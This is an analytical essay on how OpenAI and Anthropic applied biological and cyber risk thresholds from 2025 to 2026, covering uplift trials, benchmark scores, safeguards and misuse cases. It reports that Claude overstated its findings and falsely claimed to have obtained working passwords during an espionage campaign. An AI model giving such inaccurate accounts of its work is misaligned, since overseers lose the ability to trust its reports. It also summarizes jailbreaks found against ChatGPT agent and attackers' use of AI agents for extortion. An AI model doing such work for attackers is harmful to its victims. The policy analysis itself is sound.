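The system card also contains a controlled study of whether ChatGPT agent helps novices, which is easy to mistake for a test of the model's own capability. In the main wave, OpenAI hired contractors with backgrounds in science and engineering outside biology. Each took two 60-minute quizzes on producing dangerous biological agents, one about abrin (a plant toxin) and the other about anthrax. They had search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

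| Quiz | Without ChatGPT agent | With ChatGPT agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (n = 38) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (n = 48) | 0.95 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (n = 48) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (n = 33) | 0.99 |

OpenAI's p-values come from testing whether the agent's effect was larger than a Cohen's d of 0.6, not from the usual test of whether it had any effect. Cohen's d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A p-value of 0.95 is decent evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6, because the same test run in the opposite direction would give about 0.05. It doesn't show that the effect was zero. The published figures imply a d of roughly 0.25 for abrin and slightly below zero for anthrax. The 5.8-point gain for abrin has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, so the agent could have had no effect or raised scores by almost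 15 points.

More importantly, the contractors used a near-final version of the product, with its protections. If the safeguards worked, novices should have gained little, however capable the model was. OpenAI accordingly reported the study under safeguard testing and cited it as evidence that users could not assemble dangerous information bit by bit. The result is mildly reassuring about the product but provides almost no evidence about whether the underlying model belonged at High. OpenAI reported no equivalent of Anthropic's acquisition trial, which used models without safeguards.

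### GPT-5 kept the label

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and also treated its reasoning version as High. It repeated that it had no definitive evidence and said the model "remains on the cusp" of the capability. The main reason it gave was organizational readiness, since future updates might be more capable and it wanted the safeguards in place when they arrived.

SecureBio's results explain the hesitant wording. These are averages over ten runs:

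| SecureBio test | GPT-5 (reasoning) | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | None given |

GPT-5 was no better than o3 on three of the four evaluations, and only slightly better on the fourth. Yet OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High and had released o3 without that designation. By August, the label depended on when OpenAI released a model as well as on what the model could do. This is a defensible way to run a company, since turning the monitors off for one release and on for the next would save little and risk mistakes. But it means GPT-5 does not count as a second observed crossing of the threshold.

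The expectation behind the readiness argument was reasonable. Another pre-release model later scored 52.0% on SecureBio's virology test, higher than every leading model SecureBio had tested before. OpenAI does not appear to have reversed the High label, and it was still running several of the same biology tests when it released GPT-5.5.

### On time, or three months late

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision publicly. He wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards, according to Nolan's *Fortune* article, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. A model that gives advice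 close to an expert's narrows the knowledge gap. That is a good reason to worry about biology first, although such advice leaves the skill gap largely unchanged.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, took a similar view. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence but asked how well the protections would resist jailbreaks and how quickly the company would catch misuse. These were fair questions, since the UK AI Security Institute had found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product before the launch. OpenAI patched all seven but acknowledged that others might surface later.

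Outside reviewers' doubts suggest that the threshold should have been triggered earlier. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* examined the tests for o3, which matched or beat the expert baseline on most of them. The essay concluded that the results seemed to suggest dangerous capability and certainly didn't rule it out, and it criticized OpenAI for never explaining how it got from the scores to "on the cusp".

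If a small probability of danger justified the safeguards for ChatGPT agent in July, it probably justified them for o3 in April, because the two systems performed similarly on most tests and the potential harm was the same. OpenAI's best defense is that the monitors took time to build, and holding back o3 until they were ready would have been a much greater burden than switching them on. This defense is weaker because OpenAI had promised in 2023 to forecast dangerous capabilities so that slow-to-build safeguards would be ready in time. The evidence does not show that o3 could have helped a novice make a weapon, but it suggests that OpenAI applied its precaution about three months late by the standard it used in July.

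The two companies' different trigger rules help explain this. Anthropic's rule required it to act when in doubt, whereas OpenAI's version 2 lists three possible conclusions for the Safety Advisory Group: the model has crossed the threshold, it has not, or the group needs more research. OpenAI went beyond these options when it chose to treat a model as High without deciding whether it was. Because precautions under uncertainty were optional, OpenAI could also leave them off, as it did with o3.

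### Two companies with overlapping evidence

*GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a post on LessWrong, argued that OpenAI's decision should persuade people who had dismissed Anthropic's as paranoia or marketing. The decision is some evidence about motives, because OpenAI was a competitor with no reason to make Anthropic look prudent, and the safeguards had drawbacks for OpenAI.

The agreement is weaker evidence about the models. Both companies used SecureBio's virology questions and defined their thresholds around people with a basic technical education. Both relied mainly on written answers and computer-based tasks, and neither had tested whether a novice could do the laboratory work. If one company overrated the danger because of that omission, the other probably did too. OpenAI also made its decision after Anthropic had announced its own.

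To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that the leading models of mid-2025 had the dangerous ability, and that a company's tests always raise an alarm if the models have it and do so 20% of the time if they don't. One alarm raises the probability to about 21%. A second alarm from unrelated tests would raise it to about 57%, but if the second company's tests share all the flaws of the first, the probability stays at 21%. The real case is somewhere in between, because the companies consulted different specialists and only Anthropic ran a trial with unprotected models.

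A third assessor, with no stake in either American company's release, reached a similar conclusion in the same month. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) could not rule out that most of the models it examined were in its intermediate "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, and called for detailed threat modeling to support any stronger claim. But a result that covers most models can't distinguish ChatGPT agent from o3 or show which should have gotten the safeguards first.

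## What later trials and models showed about biological uplift

When Anthropic and OpenAI turned on their biology safeguards in 2025, neither had published a sizeable test of whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with a model's help. Researchers ran such a test that summer with several of the models in question. The results, published in February 2026, make it less likely that those models were dangerous in the hands of a beginner, but do not rule out a moderate effect. By then both companies had stronger models, and by June Anthropic had one it placed near its next biology threshold.

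### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They all received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using LLMs, but no protocols and no other teaching.

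The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Before the work began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

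People in the LLM group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Claude Opus 4 and o3 were available from the start, and GPT-5 was available for the last two weeks. ChatGPT agent was not among the models listed, so the trial gives only indirect evidence about OpenAI's first High designation, from models that did about as well as ChatGPT agent on most written tests.

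| Measure | With LLMs | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, from a statistical model of all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

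On the main measure, people with LLMs did slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues also fitted a model that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that LLMs make a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an 85.5% probability that LLMs help at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The two intervals in the table happen to end at the same number, but one is for finishing the whole sequence and the other is for succeeding at a single task.

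Other results also suggested that the LLM helped modestly. The LLM group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Participants who got further in eight weeks might have finished if given sixteen, but the trial ended too soon to tell.

### What nine completions can rule out

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish the core sequence. Far fewer did, and at the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a beginner's odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that LLM access had no effect.

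The trial rules out a large absolute effect under its own conditions. The 95% interval around the LLM group's result of 4 out of 77 runs from about 2% to 13%, so the models of mid-2025 probably could not have gotten more than about one beginner in eight through the core sequence in the time allowed. Experts had expected a higher success rate. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to predict the results. The median guess was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the LLM group. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

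Suppose that before the trial a developer saw a 5% chance that the models doubled a beginner's odds of finishing, and a 95% chance that they made no difference. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and would correctly find no effect about 95% of the time if there was none. The main result, which was null, would therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 5% to about 3.4%. If the developer was worried about a tripling instead, the probability would fall from 5% to about 1.5%. In the earlier invented example, the safeguards were worth keeping if the probability of danger was above 2%. A developer who considers a doubling dangerous should then keep them on, while one who worries only about a tripling could just about justify turning them off.

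The forecasters themselves reacted similarly mildly. Parry and colleagues had asked them to estimate the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not account for all of the change.

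In the same statistical model, the ratio for the core sequence was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, so 1.4 can't be treated as the improvement at each stage and multiplied over three stages to give almost threefold. The ratio is probably lower than that in part because someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at the next. The upper limit of 2.62 also can't be compared with the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable in its acquisition trial, because Anthropic's figure is a ratio of scores on a written plan, while Hong and colleagues' is a ratio of people who succeeded.

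It is also unclear whether the trial was easier or harder than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them. An attacker would have to assemble the equipment without attracting attention and make all the steps work together. But the participants had about 156 hours, while an attacker under Anthropic's threshold could take up to a year. The participants also varied widely in how much they used the models, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image to one, though heavier use did not predict success at growing cells.

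### The dispute over laboratory skill

Written tests point to much more danger. Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 beat the experts on image-based virology questions from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio built the test from 322 questions about practical troubleshooting in virology research, with original photographs and microscope images, according to *Latest from the FMF*, a post by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety. METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

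Models can also pass much of this ability on to beginners, as long as the task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy for written questions, and 47 people with technical backgrounds for programming tasks. Across eight sets of biology tasks, beginners with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without. They beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. They still did worse than the LLMs working alone.

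How much this matters depends on how heavily virology relies on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words, such as recognizing by eye that cells are unhealthy. If virology relies mostly on tacit knowledge, a model that gives perfect written advice may barely help a beginner. For a while, there was little evidence that models helped even with written plans. In a 2023 experiment by the research organization RAND, teams planned a biological attack, and the plans made with LLMs were not significantly different from those made with the internet alone. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the company's own acquisition trial, where people with Opus 4 scored far higher than the control group, as an update to that result. But both experiments measured planning, so neither could settle whether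 a lack of tacit knowledge would still hold beginners back.

Ho and Berg at Epoch AI took a middle position. They called high scores on biology tests "highly ambiguous", but gave extra weight to the VCT because it is difficult and tries to test tacit knowledge. Anthropic was more doubtful that tacit knowledge was much of a barrier. In 2024 it ran a laboratory pilot with eight people, some of whom had Claude. It saw no uplift, but even the people without Claude did surprisingly well on the basic protocols. As the company acknowledged, a pilot with so few people and such easy protocols is weak evidence for any conclusion.

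The larger trial partly supports both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. So beginners can learn at least some manual skill without a teacher, as Anthropic suspected. But they can apparently learn much of it from videos that have been available for years, which leaves less for a model to add.

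Assembling DNA, by contrast, required people to choose the right sequences and materials, and the LLMs frequently got these wrong. People with LLMs put in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Choosing correctly depends on ordinary written knowledge, which is where models have been improving fastest. The trial is therefore less reassuring about later models than it would be if participants had failed only because they lacked manual skill. Beginners also have trouble noticing when a model is wrong, and a better model would reduce that problem by making fewer mistakes.

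### The zone of ambiguity

In September 2025 Anthropic said that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. Anthropic didn't name the study, but it was almost certainly the trial by Hong and colleagues. They list the Forum and Sentinel Bio among their funders, their design matches the Forum's description, and they thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with the study. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. An AI company could want either result, since a null result makes its products look safe and a positive one justifies its safeguards. The trial's preregistration and blind assessment protect against bias in either direction.

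When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its RSP in February 2026, it described its biology evidence as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high. The company had supported a laboratory trial to find out more, and considered the results ambiguous too, especially because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

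According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the trial. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 by then.

Because of this delay, laboratory trials can't show that a new model is safe. A null result applies only to the models tested and becomes less informative with each release. If Hong and colleagues had found a large uplift, though, that would have been reason enough to worry about later models without a new trial, because those are generally better at biology.

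In an essay for METR, one of the trial's organizers proposed running such studies about twice a year, each with several models, and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to a leading biology benchmark. Skilled staff were scarcer than money, since the study took four people more than a year. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which works when people use the model through the company's own servers but not when its weights are already public.

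Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After learning the 2025 results, most of the forecasters that Parry and colleagues surveyed expected little from a repeat. Their median forecast for the LLM group was 7% in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. The same forecasters had expected too much before they saw the 2025 results, so they may now be overcorrecting.

### Whether the 2025 safeguards came too early

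The safeguards were premature only if the danger already looked negligible in mid-2025. The forecasts are the best record of what informed people believed around then, before anyone knew the results. The median forecaster expected LLMs to more than double the success rate, so it is hard to fault Anthropic or OpenAI for taking precautions against an effect most specialists thought was real.

The models were probably less useful to beginners than either company feared. The evidence suggests that neither Opus 4 nor ChatGPT agent had crossed its threshold, but it can't rule out a doubling in the success rate, and neither company ever said how large an uplift would count as "significant" or "meaningful". So the decisions were timely even if the models were below the threshold. The trial also weakens the criticism that OpenAI acted three months late, because participants could use o3 from the first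 day and few of them finished. OpenAI still treated o3 and ChatGPT agent inconsistently, but this probably did less harm than it could have.

Anthropic has since stopped trying to settle whether its models pass its threshold for help with known weapons. That threshold, now called CB-1, covers only chemical and biological weapons. The definition still refers to people with basic technical backgrounds and to "significant" help, but it now clearly requires help with deploying a weapon as well as making or obtaining one. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passed this threshold. It treated the model as CB-1 anyway, and said it would do so by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

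The old tests contributed little to that decision. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the VCT, far above the experts but about the same as its predecessor, Mythos Preview. On the two long virology tasks it scored 77% and 91%, compared with 83% and 72% for Opus 4 a year before. On one of these tasks it scored lower than two earlier models, apparently because it wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that graders gave credit for. Specialists who worked with both Mythos models thought the newer one was clearly better, so a test on which it can lose points for brevity is no longer a good measure of its capability.

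The default now covers smaller models too. In 2025 Anthropic left the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 safeguards after a debatable reading of its scores. In September 2026 it treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gave it the same chemical and biological protections as the larger Claude Opus 5. This policy is sensible when the safeguards already exist and are easy to extend to each new model. But the CB-1 label now carries almost no information about what a particular model can do, much like OpenAI's High label by the time of GPT-5.

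### Three versions of the higher threshold

OpenAI and Anthropic also had a second threshold, above the one for beginners, for graver dangers, and its wording has changed even more. OpenAI's first version, the Critical level in its 2023 beta, included models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. In March 2025 Anthropic added CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a state program. By June 2026 it had replaced this with CB-2, for models that can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's test is whether a well-resourced team with the model could design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, when it would otherwise have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

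The new wording is easier to test in one respect. "Substantially help" does not specify how much help is substantial, but researchers can at least test whether a team with a model and no specialist does as well as a team with a specialist. The new wording also appears to set a higher bar. A model that made a state's weapons scientists much faster without replacing the best of them would meet a plain reading of CBRN-4 but not of CB-2.

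That is close to what Anthropic concluded about Mythos 5. It judged that the model could not replace most forms of world-class expertise, but could probably help well-resourced expert teams develop novel biological weapons faster and "materially increase their chances of success". Under the 2025 wording, Anthropic would have struggled to argue that the model was below the threshold. OpenAI's 2023 wording is less clear, because "enable" might mean that the expert could not have succeeded without the model.

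### Claude Mythos 5 at the border

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 "near the border" of CB-2 and decided that it fell short, a judgment it called much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the border came from a defensive exercise in which teams designed a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using LLMs. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two of the world's leading experts on the problem, and three were general microbiologists. Each team used Mythos 5 and had 16 hours. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

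Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had canceled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise matches the wording of CB-2 well, but it is very small. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two of six places about 20% of the time, so the ranking could be due to chance. It would be less likely if the specialists still had an advantage, so it is some evidence that the model can substitute for specialist knowledge. But no teams worked without the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it.

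Other tests gave mixed results:

| Test of Mythos 5 | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a catastrophic biological scenario | Five teams of three: a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced LLM user | Moderate to high uplift at most stages by the teams' own account; every plan had critical gaps |
| Planning with a novel chemical agent | Seven chemists with the model, three with only the internet | Moderate uplift; plans plausible on paper but with unsolved practical problems |
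| Predicting and designing biological sequences | The model, against 57 people whom the company Dyno Therapeutics had tested since 2018 | Above the 90th percentile at prediction; one of eight attempts beat the best human design |
| Questioning by specialists | Internal and external experts | The strongest model they had evaluated, but overoptimistic and poor at recovering from its errors |

Anthropic gave two main reasons for placing the model below the threshold. The first was that it recombined published ideas well but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new, and when it did, people needed their own expertise to separate good ideas from speculation. The second was that it showed poor judgment, sometimes carrying out plans after noticing they were flawed and underestimating how errors accumulate over a long project. Anthropic also expected the model to perform worse in real projects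 than on tests, as it had seen in software engineering.

These grounds are reasonable but uncertain. No one had tested the model's designs in a laboratory, and the company expected that users could fix some of the weaknesses with better prompting and software. The decision depended on how a few experts weighed the model's strengths against its errors. A different group with the same transcripts could plausibly have reached the opposite conclusion, which was the original objection to the threshold for beginners.

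As with Opus 4, Anthropic responded to the doubt by adding protections before it had decided that the threshold was crossed. It released the underlying model for general use as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, and planned to give vetted scientists access to the biology capabilities of Mythos 5. However, it kept its existing ASL-3 security for the weights, and said that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model if it made a determined attempt. It did not think that states were making this a priority. Classifiers do not restrict someone who has stolen the weights, and state programs are among the few groups with the resources to use a model that speeds up expert teams.

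Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as CB-1 and not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, though "with some uncertainty".

Neither threshold describes the people these models seem to help most. In the chemistry tests, Mythos 5 could contribute more to users with more expertise, and several specialists said it gave them work they would otherwise have sought from a consultant. The laboratory trial found little benefit for beginners. A trained biologist who wants to make a known weapon still falls between the two thresholds, as under the 2025 wording. This gap does little harm to everyday protection, because the classifiers block dangerous questions from experts and beginners alike. It matters more for the evidence. A company that studies beginners to decide about CB-1 and elite teams to decide about CB-2 has no reason under either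 threshold to run a laboratory trial on the people in between, and nobody appears to have published one.

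## Anthropic's missing cyber threshold and the 2025 espionage campaign

In 2025, criminals and a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could not have required stronger safeguards against this beforehand, because it had no cyber threshold. Anthropic had named cyberattacks as a danger in its first policy but put off deciding what level of hacking ability would require stronger safeguards. It still had not added a threshold by mid-November 2026, though it was sometimes willing to act without one. In April 2026, for example, it withheld a model with strong hacking skills from public release.

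### How cyber lost its place

In 2023 Anthropic named CBRN weapons and cyber threats as examples of the large-scale harm people might cause with AI. The broad misuse wording of ASL-3 covered both, so a model that made a catastrophic cyberattack much more likely would have qualified, but Anthropic had no test for cyber capabilities yet. It started with biological weapons and expected to develop cyber evaluations with experts before the danger became substantial. It also planned to have world-class experts try to misuse any ASL-3 model with its safeguards on, and required them to cover cybersecurity among other subjects.

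A year later, in version 2.0, Anthropic limited the misuse threshold to CBRN weapons. Cyber operations became the only entry on a separate list of capabilities that required "significant investigation". Anthropic described this capability as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples included writing complex malware, running large, hard-to-detect intrusions, and finding ways to exploit zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about.

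The policy did not require Anthropic to act if a model could do these things. Anthropic promised to consult experts and test its models, but the tests could come after release. It would consider tiered access, in which vetted users get abilities that other people don't, and it hoped to publish updates about every six months. The policy also narrowed the requirements for the ASL-3 safeguards, which now had to withstand misuse only of the capability that had triggered them. It therefore did not require the classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 to cover hacking.

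| Version of the policy | In force from | Treatment of cyber |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Part of the general misuse threshold; evaluations planned |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | On a list for investigation; no threshold or required safeguards |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | No cyber changes recorded |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Four thresholds, none for cyber |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | No cyber threshold added |

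In its summary of the main changes in version 2.0, Anthropic explained why autonomous replication no longer triggered stronger safeguards but did not mention cyber. By version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as the latest in mid-November 2026, it had also removed the investigation list.

### The reasons for leaving it open

In 2024, Anthropic gave two reasons for not setting a cyber threshold. It did not yet know where the threshold belonged or what safeguards should go with it. It also thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, because defenders could use the same skills. It saw no clear reason, by contrast, to expect defenses against CBRN weapons to improve at the same pace.

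Both reasons have some merit. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can exploit it or report it, and a fix protects everyone who installs it. Protecting people against a pathogen takes longer. Filtering is also harder for cyber than for biology, because programmers and security staff routinely ask about vulnerabilities, while few people have an innocent reason to ask how to spread a pathogen.

These differences affect the cost of safeguards, C, and the harm they avert, H. The earlier invented example put the trigger at a 2% probability of danger. Suppose that for a cyber filter C is 5 instead of 1, because the filter blocks more legitimate work, and H is 10 instead of 50, because defenders also benefit from the models. The trigger then rises to 50%. That would justify a higher threshold for cyber than for biology, or milder safeguards, but it is a poor argument for having no threshold.

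Despite the uncertainty, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both written cyber thresholds by May 2024. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of leading AI developers. Microsoft's is close to Anthropic's description, including the zero-days and complex malware, but it also specifies a user of low to medium skill and assigns a risk level. Magic, a smaller AI company, set a numerical threshold, which a model crosses if it makes finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert.

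Jackson and colleagues also listed Anthropic's description in their table of thresholds, with "N/A" as its risk level. The mistake is understandable because the description reads like a threshold.

Anthropic did not explain in version 3.0 of the policy why cyber was missing. One possible reason is that it had changed its definition of catastrophe. In 2026 the word meant the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack could easily meet the 2023 definition but fall far short of the 2026 one. This is a guess, because Anthropic did not connect the new definition with cyber.

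Anthropic did set out tiers of cyber-offense capability in the compliance framework it published under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major AI company to do so. The company could therefore describe levels of cyber capability two months before it issued a safety policy without any. Jackson and colleagues found that the tiers take account of how new and persistent an attack is and how much of it is automated, which are more useful distinctions than "sophisticated".

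### What Claude did for attackers in 2025

Anthropic published its first group of serious cases in August 2025. In the worst of them, according to Jackson and colleagues, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations within a month and threaten to expose it. The agent did most of the work, including writing ransom notes that demanded up to $500,000. In other cases, North Korean operatives who could barely program had used AI to hold engineering jobs at Fortune 500 companies, and people without expertise in cryptography were selling ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

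In all three cases, AI made up for skills that people lacked. Anthropic had built its biology threshold around this problem, but its description of dangerous cyber operations didn't mention the attacker's skill.

The espionage campaign became public in November. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002, and said it had detected the activity in mid-September. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and breached a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

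Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some outside security researchers doubted that the campaign was as automated as Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. Others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that defenders normally share after an attack, so outsiders could not check its account or look for the same intruders.

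If AI's share of the work is measured in working time, then at 80% each hour of human labor produces as much as five hours did before, and at 90% as much as ten. A threshold like Magic's, set at a tenfold saving, would therefore be met at the top of Anthropic's range but not at the bottom. If the skeptics are right and the true share was closer to half, the attackers only doubled their output per hour of human labor. An estimate of "tactical work" also doesn't account for how much each task mattered, and choosing the target may matter more than many routine steps.

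The skeptics' objections are weaker against the August cases, which depend on what unskilled people managed to do rather than on a percentage. But the harm in both groups of cases was small by the policy's standards. If all 17 victims had paid the highest ransom demanded, the total would have been $8.5 million, not counting repairs and the damage from stolen data. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the hundreds of billions of dollars that the policy counted as a catastrophe in 2023. The cases are therefore good evidence that Claude helped attackers, but much weaker evidence that it was close to helping them cause a catastrophe.

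### How quickly the ability grew

Misuse reports depend on what a company notices and chooses to publish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their cyber capability directly. It estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that leading models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and later models did better than either trend predicted.

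A revision this large would upset any plan to have safeguards ready in time. Suppose a company decides that models will need safeguards once they can complete tasks 16 times longer than today's, which is four doublings. The company has 32 months to prepare on the November estimate, but less than 19 on the February estimate. Even the six-monthly updates that Anthropic hoped to publish would have been rather slow, because at the faster pace the tasks become about 2.4 times longer between updates.

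AISI also runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model finished 6 of 10 in May. The improvement could be luck, since if the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. Finishing at all matters more than the improvement, because a model that can complete every step once may succeed again if an attacker keeps trying.

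The simulation had no defenders watching for intruders, so it doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. It does answer one of the doubts about the espionage campaign, because it shows that by spring 2026 a model could carry out a long attack without a person doing the difficult parts, at least on an undefended network, whatever share of the work Claude did in 2025.

### Restricting Mythos Preview without a rule

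Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

No cyber threshold required this. Anthropic was using its general freedom to be more careful than the policy required. Only days before, in version 3.1, which took effect on 2 April, it had clarified that it could pause development, or take similar measures, whenever it thought this appropriate.

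The restriction appears to have helped defenders. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Security staff rated more than 33,000 of the total critical or high severity.

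The numbers are rough. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders Through* (2026), they come from 33 survey reports that covered only some of the partners, and the organizations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true figures are higher, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it.

In 2024, Anthropic suggested that the defensive value of hacking skills might make stronger safeguards unnecessary. These results show that the defensive value was large, but defenders got it while Anthropic was keeping the model from everyone else. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to the public on the day defenders got it, attackers could have searched for the same flaws before the owners fixed them. Giving defenders a head start is itself a safeguard, and Anthropic had listed tiered access as a possibility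 in 2024.

Anthropic later replaced the closed list with finer controls. For Claude Fable 5, it sorted cyber requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a request's group determines whether the model allows, monitors or blocks it. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a broader Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access.

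To test the levels, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that require a cyber operation with several stages, and let it attempt each one five times:

| Access | Who can apply | Result of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | All blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 46 blocked at some point; 4 succeeded |
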